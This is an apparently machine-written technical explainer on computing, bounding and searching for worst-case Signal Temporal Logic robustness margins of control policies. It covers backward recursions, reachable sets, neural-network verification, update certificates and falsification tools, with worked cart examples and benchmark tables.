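Two worst-case margins are comparable only if they use the same formula, thresholds, scaling and semantics. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a robustness measure as a choice of predicate measure together with functions that act as the minimum and maximum. A report that gives only the formula therefore does not fully define the number.

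The sign of a robustness score is easier to compare than its size. Two teams that use equivalent formulas and measures that are sound in both directions will agree on whether a given run satisfies the specification, provided neither score is zero. To compare sizes, they need to recompute the margins from the original trajectories or models, because a published minimum doesn't show which predicate determined it or what values the other predicates had.

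## When can the minimum be computed or bounded with proof?

A finite set of test runs gives only an upper bound on the worst-case margin, because an untested run may do worse. A proof must give a lower bound that holds for every possible run. In a small finite system with a known model, a short calculation gives the exact minimum. For neural-network policies in continuous systems, available methods usually prove only a lower bound, but a positive bound is enough to establish safety.

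### Working backwards through a finite system

Take the invariant "always[0,n] h > 0", and let Wₜ(s) be the lowest value of h that can occur from step t onwards if the system is in state s at step t. Then

Wₜ(s) = min over a and s′ of min( h(s,a), Wₜ₊₁(s′) )

where a ranges over the actions that the policy supports in s, and s′ over the states that can follow. No steps remain after step n, so Wₙ₊₁ is plus infinity everywhere. The calculation starts at step n and works back to step 0. The worst-case margin is the lowest W₀(s) among the allowed starting states.

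For the cart policy that moves 2 at x = 2 with probability 0.01, the calculation has five entries.

| Step | x | Supported moves | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | h = 0.5 | W₃(1) = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | h = −0.5 | W₃(0) = −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | lowest of 0.5 and W₃(1), or −0.5 and W₃(0) | W₂(2) = −0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | lower of 1.5 and W₂(2) | W₁(3) = −0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | lower of 2.5 and W₁(3) | W₀(5) = −0.5 |

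If the program records which action gives each minimum, it also recovers a worst run, here the moves 2, 1, 2, 0. The program needs the possible transitions as input, but not their probabilities.

The computation takes one update per possible transition per step. A cart that may take any of its three moves in any of its six positions has 18 transitions, so a 100-step specification takes 1,800 updates. Checking the move sequences one by one would take 3¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The number of states, rather than the number of steps, is the obstacle. A robot whose state has ten components, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 10²⁰ states.

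Similar recursions work for other operators. For "eventually[0,n] h > 0", the inner minimum becomes a maximum:

Eₜ(s) = min over a and s′ of max( h(s,a), Eₜ₊₁(s′) )

with Eₙ₊₁ equal to minus infinity. For "φ until[0,n] ψ" with predicate functions p and q, the quantity to minimise is max( q, min( p, Uₜ₊₁(s′) ) ). Working backwards, neither recursion has to store the best value so far, which the forward calculation over reachable pairs needed.

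Formulas built with "and" and "always" split into parts, because both operators take a minimum, which can be swapped with the minimum over runs. To evaluate "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] h > 0", one can compute the worst-case margin of the inner "eventually" from every state, then run the recursion for invariants with that margin in place of h.

The worst-case margin of an "or" doesn't split in this way. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start and then goes to either the left room or the right room, and each predicate function is +1 in its room and −1 elsewhere. "Eventually left" and "eventually right" each have a worst-case margin of −1, but "eventually left or eventually right" has a worst-case margin of +1 because every run reaches one of the rooms. Taking the larger of the two separate minimums therefore gives a valid lower bound, −1, but not the exact value. The same loss occurs when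 an "always" is nested inside an "eventually". In these cases, an exact calculation needs the state to include some history.

### Evaluating a policy is not the same as finding the best one

Control theorists have long computed values of this kind under the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Their recursion usually chooses the best action instead of following a given policy. For an invariant in a deterministic system, where f(s,a) is the next state, it is

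Vₜ(s) = max over a of min( h(s,a), Vₜ₊₁(f(s,a)) )

For the cart, V₀(5) is 4.5 because the cart can stand still, while the example policy's W₀(5) is −0.5. V is an upper bound on the worst-case margin of every policy, so a positive V shows only that some sequence of actions satisfies the specification. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use this kind of analysis to check whether a mission is feasible. They compute the set of states from which the system can satisfy an STL formula, using a neural network to speed up the calculation. A deployed policy may still fail from a state in that set.

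So and colleagues show that even a correct V may not lead to a good policy when the formula has no deadline. Their example has states 0 and 1, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually. Staying in state 0 has the same value as moving to state 1, because the system can always move one step later. A policy that picks any action with the highest value may therefore stay in state 0 forever.

To fix this, they find the shortest deadline under which the best value is still achievable, then act as if that deadline applied. They prove that the resulting policy gets the highest achievable margin from any history, including one in which an earlier controller acted badly. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, exact value functions, and predicate functions that take finitely many values.

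It covers "always" and "until" formulas whose parts are plain conditions, many nested "until" formulas, and any "or" of formulas it already covers. It has no general rule for "and", although many such formulas can be rewritten in a form it does cover. Choosing the best actions in a deterministic system means taking a maximum, which can swap places with the maximum in "or" but not with the minimum in "and". For example, a robot in a corridor with two one-way doors may be able to reach either room A or room B, but not both. Evaluating a fixed stochastic policy reverses the difficulty, making "and" easy and "or" hard, as described above.

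So and colleagues also use the value function as a filter, which allows an action if the specification remains achievable afterwards. If the formula has no deadlines, the filtered policy can again postpone the task forever. They prove that every filtered run satisfies the formula if every "until" (and so every "eventually") has a deadline.

### Reachable sets

A program can track sets of states in a continuous system, which has too many states to list one by one. It starts from the set of allowed initial states and, at each step, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. The lowest value of h over these sets is a lower bound on the worst-case margin of an invariant.

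The sets are usually too large, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose the cart has real-valued positions, starts anywhere between 4.9 and 5.1 metres from the wall, and moves 40% of its remaining distance at each step, so a = 0.4x. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity.

| After move | True positions | Interval arithmetic |
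|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 to 3.06 | 2.86 to 3.14 |
| 2 | 1.76 to 1.84 | 1.60 to 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.06 to 1.10 | 0.81 to 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.26 to 1.03 |

The true worst-case margin for "always[0,3] h > 0" is 0.135, but the interval bound is −0.236, which is too low to prove safety. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible move from the smallest possible position, although a cart in the smallest position makes the smallest move. Splitting the starting interval into four equal pieces and analysing each one separately raises the lowest bound to 0.04, which proves that the cart is safe. Many verification tools bound each region and split any region where the bound is inconclusive. Better tools also use shapes that preserve some of the dependence between quantities.

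A stochastic policy fits into this scheme if its random actions stay within known bounds. The program treats each random draw as an extra unknown that can take any value in its range. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a proof has to be about probabilities instead. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space of a linear system into cells and, for each pair of cells, proves an upper bound on the probability of moving from one to the other in one step. A backward recursion, like the one for W but with a weighted sum in place of the minimum, combines these bounds into an upper bound on the probability of being in an unsafe state after k steps. The bound is loose when cells are large, because the calculation treats every state in a cell as the worst one.

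### Writing the margin as a neural network

Reachable sets handle invariants directly, but a general STL margin mixes minimums and maximums over many time steps. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the margin itself into a neural network, so that existing network-analysis tools can process it. They use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

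min(x, y) = ½ ( ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) )

The first two terms add up to x + y and the last two to −|x − y|. Changing the last two signs to plus gives the maximum. To find the minimum over many time steps, the network takes the minimum of each pair of values, then of each pair of results, and so on. Its depth therefore grows only logarithmically with the run's length.

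They place this network after a second one, which computes the run using one copy of the controller and one copy of the system model for each time step. The combined network takes a starting state as input and returns the margin of the resulting run. Joining the two networks requires no training. If a tool can compute the exact range of outputs over all allowed starting states, the lower end of that range is the worst-case margin.

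Hashemi and colleagues tested an exact method and a faster approximate one. In the first two systems below, the controller had to reach a target region within a time window while avoiding two other regions. In the third, a car had to restore a safe distance soon after getting too close to the car ahead.

| System | Steps | Method | Computed range of margins | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 100 | Exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s |
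| Two-dimensional | 100 | Approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three-dimensional | 50 | Exact | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s |
| Three-dimensional | 50 | Approximate | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Cruise control | 53 | Exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s |
| Cruise control | 53 | Approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

The approximate method was 11 to 44 times faster, but it could verify only the cruise controller, which had a large margin. A policy with a large margin takes less computation to verify because a rough bound is enough.

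The formula also affects the running time. For a controller with one hidden layer of eight neurons, the exact method took 78 seconds for a formula that required visiting two regions in order, 1,955 seconds for three regions and 2,369 seconds for four. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the last time window by one step, the lowest margin fell to −0.33 and the method correctly rejected the controller.

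A larger controller, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, required splitting the starting region into 25 squares. Each square took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, for a total of about 4.3 hours. The lowest margin over all 25 was 0.18. The system was linear, with two state variables, and ran for 60 steps.

### How far exact proof can go

Some of this computation is unavoidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several hardness results. Verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no method solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Verifying simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which is much harder. Checking a formula of linear temporal logic on a finite system is PSPACE-complete, although the recursion for a single invariant takes little computation. Long formulas make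 the general problem hard because they can require the checker to track a lot of history.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can work in all cases. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even if the system around the controller is trivial and the network has a fixed depth and only three inputs and outputs. A network that repeatedly receives its own output can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation. Predicting whether the system reaches a state is therefore as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program stops.

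This doesn't conflict with the exact results of Hashemi and colleagues, because their formulas all have a finite horizon. With a ReLU or linear model, a finite number of steps can be written as one larger network, so the exact method will finish given enough time and memory. When the physical system is non-linear, safety is undecidable even over a limited period, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). This is why that paper and many others deliberately overestimate the set of reachable states.

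Großmann points out that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted problem hard. They rule out a general procedure that always answers quickly, but a particular controller may still be easy to verify.

The methods that scale best in practice check single decisions. Marzari and colleagues compare tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance, pole balancing and a simulated lunar lander. Methods that propagate bounds through the network scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead one collision-avoidance network to an unsafe action. A method that proves bounds took 13 seconds to cover 91% of the unsafe region, and a method that relies partly on sampling took 0.3 seconds to cover about the same share, with an error of 0.06%.

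Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for such a comparison over whole runs. They name scalability as the main bottleneck, since each extra step enlarges the set of states to consider. Policies with memory are even harder to analyze, because the analysis must also cover every internal state that a real history could produce. Transformers lack the piecewise-linear structure that many tools rely on, because they use attention and softmax.

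Tools for conventional controllers can handle richer formulas. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes STLmc, a program that checks whether the margin exceeds a chosen threshold ε in every behaviour of a system. It translates the question into logical and arithmetic constraints, and a solver searches for a counterexample. Repeating the check with different thresholds would bracket the worst-case margin. The guarantee holds up to a time limit and a limit on the number of discrete changes in a run. In the experiments, the limit on discrete changes was 20 for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for models with general differential equations. The benchmarks include thermostats, water tanks and cars, but no learned policies.

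### Proof from a grid of runs

A different method needs only simulated runs and a limit on how fast the margin can change. Let g(z) be the margin of the run that starts from input z, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Choose a grid in which every allowed input is within a distance η of some grid point. For any input z with nearest grid point z₀,

g(z) ≥ g(z₀) − Lη ≥ (lowest margin on the grid) − Lη

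The true minimum therefore lies between the grid minimum minus Lη and the grid minimum itself.

For the cart that moves 40% of its remaining distance, one run is enough to prove that the minimum margin is positive. The run from x = 5 has margin 0.148, every allowed start is within 0.1 metres of x = 5, and L is 0.6, so the minimum is at least 0.148 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.088. Proving that the minimum is positive with interval arithmetic required splitting the starting interval.

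The grid becomes too large to simulate when there are many inputs. Suppose the inputs range over a unit cube, L is 2, and the bound may be at most 0.1 below the grid minimum. Then η can be at most 0.05. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, this takes 10 grid points along each axis. In 5 dimensions the grid has 10⁵ points, which is few enough to simulate. In 20 dimensions it has 10²⁰, which would take about three million years at a million simulations per second.

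Randomness makes this worse, because each random draw adds a dimension. Two state variables and one bounded random draw at each of 50 steps give 52 dimensions. L can also grow with the length of the run. If each step can multiply a small difference by 1.2, a difference at the start can be 9,100 times larger after 50 steps.

Hashemi and colleagues reduce the number of runs by refining the grid only where they need to. They divide the starting region into boxes, compute the margin at each corner, and calculate a Lipschitz constant for each box. A box is safe if its lowest corner margin exceeds its Lipschitz constant times its diagonal. If any corner has a negative margin, it is a counterexample and the policy fails. They split the remaining boxes and repeat the tests. If the constants stay bounded, the process eventually ends unless the worst-case margin is exactly zero.

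On a small example with two state variables, none of the first 4 squares passed. After they were split into 16, half passed, and the rest passed after one more split. The whole proof took 90 seconds. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, three of which could vary at the start, most of the 64 starting boxes took about 40 minutes each. For systems described by general non-linear differential equations, the calculated Lipschitz constants were so large that the method reached no conclusion.

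### Certificates that survive a policy update

Developers often keep training a policy after they have verified it, and a proof about the old parameters does not directly cover the new ones. A positive worst-case margin can extend the proof to nearby parameters. Suppose the worst-case margin is m, and changing the parameters by a distance d changes the margin of any run by at most L × d. Then every policy whose parameters are less than m/L away from the verified ones has a positive margin on every verified run.

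For the cart, the parameter is the fraction of the remaining distance that it moves. At the current value of 0.4, the worst-case margin is 0.135. Between fractions of 0.37 and 0.43, the margin changes by at most 5.2 times the change in the fraction. The certified distance is therefore 0.135/5.2, or about 0.026, so any fraction between 0.374 and 0.426 is safe. The true upper limit is about 0.435, and there is no lower limit, since a cart that moves less is safer. The certificate is conservative because it allows for the same loss of margin whether the fraction rises or falls.

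Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes this rule for systems that modify their own parameters. Here, m is the smallest distance to an obstacle over a fixed list of verified scenarios, and L limits how far a change in the parameters can move a trajectory. The check takes very little compute because it only measures the distance between two sets of parameters, but it doesn't cover scenarios outside the list. Because small updates add up, the distance must always be measured from the verified parameters.

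The rule is only as reliable as the value used for L. Scrivens reports analytical bounds for models with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters. In a larger test, Scrivens used the language model GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters and counted an update as safe if the model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, stayed below twice its original value. For this test, he estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. All 50 random updates within the chosen distance were safe, and 8 of 100 updates outside it were unsafe.

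This is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears. The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so m/L is about 97. But Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector, and the test used that cap. The test therefore shows that random updates within a much smaller region were safe, but it doesn't show that m/L is a valid limit.

The rule can also fail for stochastic policies. If the cart never moves 2 at x = 2, its worst-case margin is 0.5. An update that raises the probability of this move from zero to one in a billion barely changes the parameters but lowers the margin to −0.5, so no finite L exists. The rule works for deterministic policies, and for stochastic ones whose range of possible actions shifts smoothly with the parameters.

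*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a box in parameter space instead of a single distance. Each parameter has its own permitted range, so parameters with little effect on safety can change more. The method starts from a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. It then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action.

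Inside the box, the policy's most likely action must be safe in all of these states. To prove this, Anisimov and colleagues add up the probabilities of the safe actions. If k actions are safe and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1) and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on this total over the box. During later training, the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

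They tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must avoid holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one layout, retrained it on another, and then tested it on the original.

| Retraining method | Safe runs on the original layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

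These are averages over ten training runs on a 4 × 4 grid. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt remained safe on the original layout but did slightly worse on the new one. Nothing guarantees that the box contains a good policy for the new task.

Scrivens's rule applies to continuous systems and uses the size of the margin, but covers only the listed scenarios. SafeAdapt covers every state and doesn't need a full model of the dynamics, but its certificate holds only if the number of states is finite, each state has a safe action, and the deployed policy always takes its most likely action rather than sampling.

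### When the model is wrong

All the proofs about whole runs assume that the model includes everything the real system can do. A positive margin leaves some room for error, and how much depends on whether errors shrink or grow over time.

Suppose each move of the real cart ends up to e metres from where the model predicts. The cart that moves 40% of its remaining distance corrects part of each error, because it moves less when it is closer to the wall. By step 3 its position is off by at most e + 0.6e + 0.36e = 1.96e, which changes h by at most 1.18e. Its margin of 0.135 is therefore large enough for errors of up to 0.11 metres per move. If each step instead multiplied earlier errors by 1.2, the total error after 50 steps could be about 45,000e, which is too large for any realistic margin.

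The same question applies to the results of Hashemi and colleagues, because in several of their examples the model of the physical system was itself a neural network, trained on a million or more simulated transitions. The proof for the two-dimensional system establishes a worst-case margin of 0.015 for that network. Whether the original equations also satisfy the specification depends on how far the network's predictions differ from them along every run, and a low average training error doesn't bound that difference.

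## How do testers search for the worst case?

When a proof is out of reach, testers can look for a counterexample. Falsification is a search for a run with a negative margin, and it needs only a simulator and a program that computes margins. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) set out the method in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which extends a shorter paper from 2010. The search treats the margin as a cost to minimise:

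1. Choose a starting state and any inputs or disturbances that the tester controls.
2. Simulate the run.
3. Compute its margin.
4. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise, use the margins found so far to choose new values, and return to step 2.

Testers have to represent an input that varies over time as a short list of numbers before an optimiser can search over it. In one example, Abbas and colleagues describe 30 seconds of a car's throttle by seven constant values, so the search has seven dimensions. The specification requires that either the car stays under 120 km/h throughout or the engine stays under 4,500 rpm throughout. The search found a violation after 41 simulations.

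Suppose the cart's controller plays back the careful moves 2, 1, 1, 0, and the wind can push the cart up to 0.3 metres towards the wall after each of the first three moves. The margin is then 0.5 minus the total push. A search might go like this.

| Simulation | Pushes (m) | Margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | Try a change |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | Keep the change |
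| 3 | 0.2, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 | Go back to simulation 2 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.1 | Stop |

A pass/fail score would be the same for the first three runs, so the search would have no reason to prefer larger pushes.

### What the result means

The lowest margin found is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. In the example, the true minimum is −0.4, with all three pushes at 0.3 metres, but the search stopped at −0.1. A tester who wants the worst case rather than just one violation has to let the search continue after the first negative margin.

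If the search had stopped after three simulations, the lowest value found would have been 0.1, although violations exist. Failing to find a violation therefore does not by itself prove that there are none. It is stronger evidence if the same search has found rare violations in similar systems, but it gives no lower bound on the margin without further assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the margin can change.

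Barring numerical error, a negative margin shows that the simulated system can violate the specification. Abbas and colleagues point out that a simulator only approximates the true trajectory, so a margin very close to zero may have the wrong sign.

### How optimisers choose the next run

The margin usually has many local minima, and testers often can't compute its gradient because they treat the simulator as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) review the methods that work under these conditions in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

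*Simulated annealing* makes a random change to the current inputs. It always accepts a change that lowers the margin. If a change raises the margin by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−βd). With β = 10, it accepts a rise of 0.1 about 37% of the time. Accepting some rises lets the search leave a local minimum. Abbas and colleagues use this method and adjust β as the search runs, so that it accepts about as many changes as it rejects.

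*Evolutionary methods* keep a population of inputs and create new ones from those with the lowest margins. The most common one in falsification tools is CMA-ES, which draws inputs from a normal distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest margins.

The *cross-entropy method* also learns a distribution. It draws a batch of inputs, keeps the fraction with the lowest margins (often between 1% and 20%), fits a new distribution to them and repeats. For the cart, each round would favour larger pushes. Testers mainly use the method to estimate the probability of rare failures, because they can correct for sampling failures more often than they would normally occur.

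*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the margins seen so far, then simulates inputs where the predicted margin is low or the prediction is uncertain. This suits slow simulators, but the usual models scale poorly to many dimensions or many data points.

*Tree search* builds a run one disturbance at a time and extends promising partial runs. It can sometimes stop early. For example, once the cart has hit the wall, no later move can make the margin of "always h > 0" positive again.

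*Reinforcement-learning adversaries* are policies trained to cause failures. An adversary observes the state at each step and chooses a disturbance, and its reward is higher when the margin is lower. It can handle long runs because it learns a rule for choosing disturbances rather than one long list of them, but training may take many simulations.

How much the margin helps depends on how rare violations are. Abbas and colleagues compared simulated annealing with uniform random testing, allowing up to 1,000 simulations per search and repeating each search 100 times. They tested both methods on the car's automatic transmission and on a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. The modulator's violations become rarer as the allowed input range narrows.

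| System | Searches that found a violation: annealing | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, specification 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, specification 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Transmission, specification 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Transmission, specifications 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

Random testing is slightly better when violations are common, since annealing can get stuck near a local minimum. For specifications 4 and 5, the experiment doesn't show whether violations are absent or very rare.

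### Current tools

An annual competition compares falsification tools on shared problems. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Eight tools took part, with ten trials per specification and a limit of 1,500 simulations per trial. The systems tested include an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a pacemaker, and two systems with neural-network controllers.

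The table covers four specifications and four of the tools, with inputs in a fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those trials in parentheses.

| Specification | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
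| Transmission: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| Transmission: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Neural-network magnet controller: position settles after each change | 10 (277) | – | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |

CRLFal is a reinforcement-learning adversary. Its reward depends on how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation, so it gets feedback before the run ends. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, with the specification and the margins of earlier tests, and the model proposes new inputs. On the first two specifications, the first proposed input to be simulated caused a violation in every trial. The prompts kept the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", so the model may have relied on general knowledge about cars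 or on having seen this public benchmark before.

The first row shows why random testing can fail. Part-X, another search method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimated with 95% confidence that violating inputs make up at most 0.056% of the search space. At that rate, 1,500 random simulations would contain fewer than one violation on average. Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, after about 31 simulations on average.

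Khandait and colleagues don't pick a winner, and the numbers in the table aren't a straightforward ranking because the tools were run under different conditions. The Ψ-TaLiRo entries come from a method that shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the specifications for a system, while CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial. The designers of another tool, ATheNA, wrote extra scoring functions by hand after studying each model.

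The steam condenser's recurrent neural network controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. No tool reported a violation, but the controller may still be unsafe.

The organisers also replayed the submitted inputs through a separate checker. It rejected some violations reported by FalCAuN, a tool that samples signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens between them. A tester should do the same before treating a negative margin as a real failure.

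### Flat and badly scaled margins

The search has no direction to follow if nearby inputs all give the same margin. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) demonstrate this on the automatic transmission in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*. One specification forbids a run that exceeds speed 50 in the first ten seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next ten, and reaches fourth gear in the last ten. The gear is always a whole number, so the margin is constant over large regions of the input space. CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because its first samples all had the same margin.

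Bad scaling can hide a slope that would otherwise guide the search. Ernst and Fejlek started CMA-ES from 50 random points on a specification about engine revolutions, and 12 searches found a violation within 2,500 simulations. They then added a speed requirement with "and". Any run that violated the original specification also violated the combined one, but none of the 50 searches found a violation.

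The likely reason is that the speed part has much smaller values, which hide changes in the engine part. If the speed part's margin is 30, the combined margin stays at 30 while the engine part's margin falls from 800 to 100, so the search gets no signal that it is approaching a violation.

ForeSee avoids comparing the two scales by minimising the margins of different parts of the formula separately. It chooses the parts with a tree search. Rescaling the predicates can also help, but the tester may not know the range of each signal in advance.

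Ernst and Fejlek's own method, output space exploration, generates new runs without using the margin. It keeps a library of past runs and picks a random target, such as a speed of 70 at 12 seconds. It then takes the past run that came closest to the target, randomly changes its inputs and adds the new run to the library. The search focuses more on rarely visited outputs, so the runs become more varied.

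The method succeeded in 385 of 400 trials, ten on each of 40 transmission specifications, compared with 237 for uniform random testing. It solved the gear specification in nine of ten trials and the original engine specification in six, while uniform random testing solved neither. A random method that favours extreme inputs did nearly as well overall, with 359 successes. This kind of exploration finds violations but isn't designed to make them worse, so a tester who wants the worst-case margin can use its runs as starting points for an optimiser.

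### When the policy is random

Abbas and colleagues assume a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same run. A stochastic policy makes the score noisy. For example, the cart policy that moves 2 at x = 2 with probability 0.01 usually scores 0.5 from x = 5 but occasionally scores −0.5.

This noise doesn't create false violations, since every simulated run is one that the policy can produce. But it can make the search abandon a dangerous input after a run that happens to be safe. The tester also needs to record the random draws to reproduce a failure. The three common ways to deal with the noise minimise different quantities.

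| Method | What the search minimises | Result for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the random seed | The margin under one sequence of random draws | 0.5 with 99% of seeds, −0.5 with 1% |
| Average repeated runs | The expected margin | About 0.49 |
| Let the search choose the draws | The margin over all possible runs | −0.5 |

*Fixing the seed* makes the score repeatable, so the search can compare two starting states under the same draws. But if the chosen seed doesn't produce the bad move, further searching from x = 5 won't find it. Treating the seed as a search variable helps little, because neighbouring seeds usually produce unrelated runs, so their scores can't guide the optimiser and the search amounts to random sampling.

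Averaging repeated runs of each input reduces the noise, but the search then finds the input with the lowest mean margin, which may not be the input with the worst possible run. The tester should at least keep the lowest margin from each set of repeats, since it is a tighter upper bound on the worst-case margin than the average and requires no extra runs.

*Letting the search choose the draws* is the only one of the three that targets the worst-case margin. The simulator usually turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into an action, so the search can supply u instead. But for the cart, the margin is the same for every u outside the 1% of values that trigger the bad move, so it is better to let the search choose directly among the actions the policy can take. There is a choice only at x = 2, so two simulations cover every possible run.

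For a Gaussian policy, testers can search over how many standard deviations each action component lies from its mean, within a stated limit. As with truncation, the result depends on that limit. Each component adds one variable per step, so a two-dimensional action over 50 steps adds 100. If the environment is also random, testers must also search over its random draws, each of which adds another variable.

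Tree search and reinforcement-learning adversaries suit these long sequences of choices. Corso and colleagues describe a tree search in which each new branch uses a fresh random seed to draw the next disturbance. The search keeps the earlier part of the run and changes only what follows, so it has more structure than a search that uses one seed for the whole run. An adversary can target the worst case only if it controls every random draw. Otherwise, standard training lowers the expected margin. Bayesian optimisation can also handle noisy scores, but its usual models estimate the average score for each input.

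A search over the draws can return an extremely unlikely run. For the nearly deterministic softmax cart policy, it would find the one-in-a-trillion run with margin −2.5. *Most-likely failure analysis* instead looks for the most probable violation. One version, adaptive stress testing, rewards the adversary for reaching a failure and adds the logarithm of each disturbance's probability to the reward, so likely disturbances are penalized less. This search no longer finds the worst-case margin, but it can distinguish between policies with the same worst-case margin.

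### Searching for the smallest dangerous change

Testers can use the same approach to look for changes to the system that make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues introduced a two-layer search for this in their 2023 paper. The upper layer selects a deviation, such as a heavier cart or a stronger motor. The lower layer runs an ordinary falsification search on the changed system and returns the lowest margin it finds. The upper layer uses that margin and the size of the deviation to choose the next one, looking for the smallest deviation with a negative margin.

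For the careful cart with overshooting wheels, the margin is 0.5 − 4δ. The upper layer might test overshoots of 20% (margin −0.3), 10% (0.1) and then 13% (−0.02). The smallest violating deviation found, 13%, is an upper bound on the true tolerance of 12.5%. If the lower layer misses a violation, the search can make the policy look more tolerant than it is.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of eight systems. They left out lane keeping because it took too long to run, and varied two parameters in each of the others. Each search tried 100 deviations and ran three times, with either random sampling or CMA-ES in the upper layer. PID, LQR and MPC are classical control methods, and the other controllers come from reinforcement learning. The table combines the three runs and gives normalised distances, where zero means no change to the system.

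| System | Controller | Violations in 300: random | Violations in 300: CMA-ES | Nearest violation: random | Nearest violation: CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | PID | 27 | 17 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Pole balancing | DQN (learned) | 66 | 69 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Lunar lander | LQR | 73 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lunar lander | PPO (learned) | 99 | 74 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Car on a circle | PPO (learned) | 98 | 22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
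| Car on a track | PPO (learned) | 88 | 76 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Cruise control | MPC | 1 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Cruise control | SAC (learned) | 55 | 43 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Fuel control | PID | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Fuel control | DDPG (learned) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Water tank | PID | 108 | 61 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Water tank | TD3 (learned) | 90 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

CMA-ES found the nearer violation in seven of the ten cases with violations. It usually found fewer violations overall, because it concentrated on the boundary between safe and unsafe deviations. It did poorly with the PID pole balancer, whose margin was flat across the safe region and then dropped abruptly.

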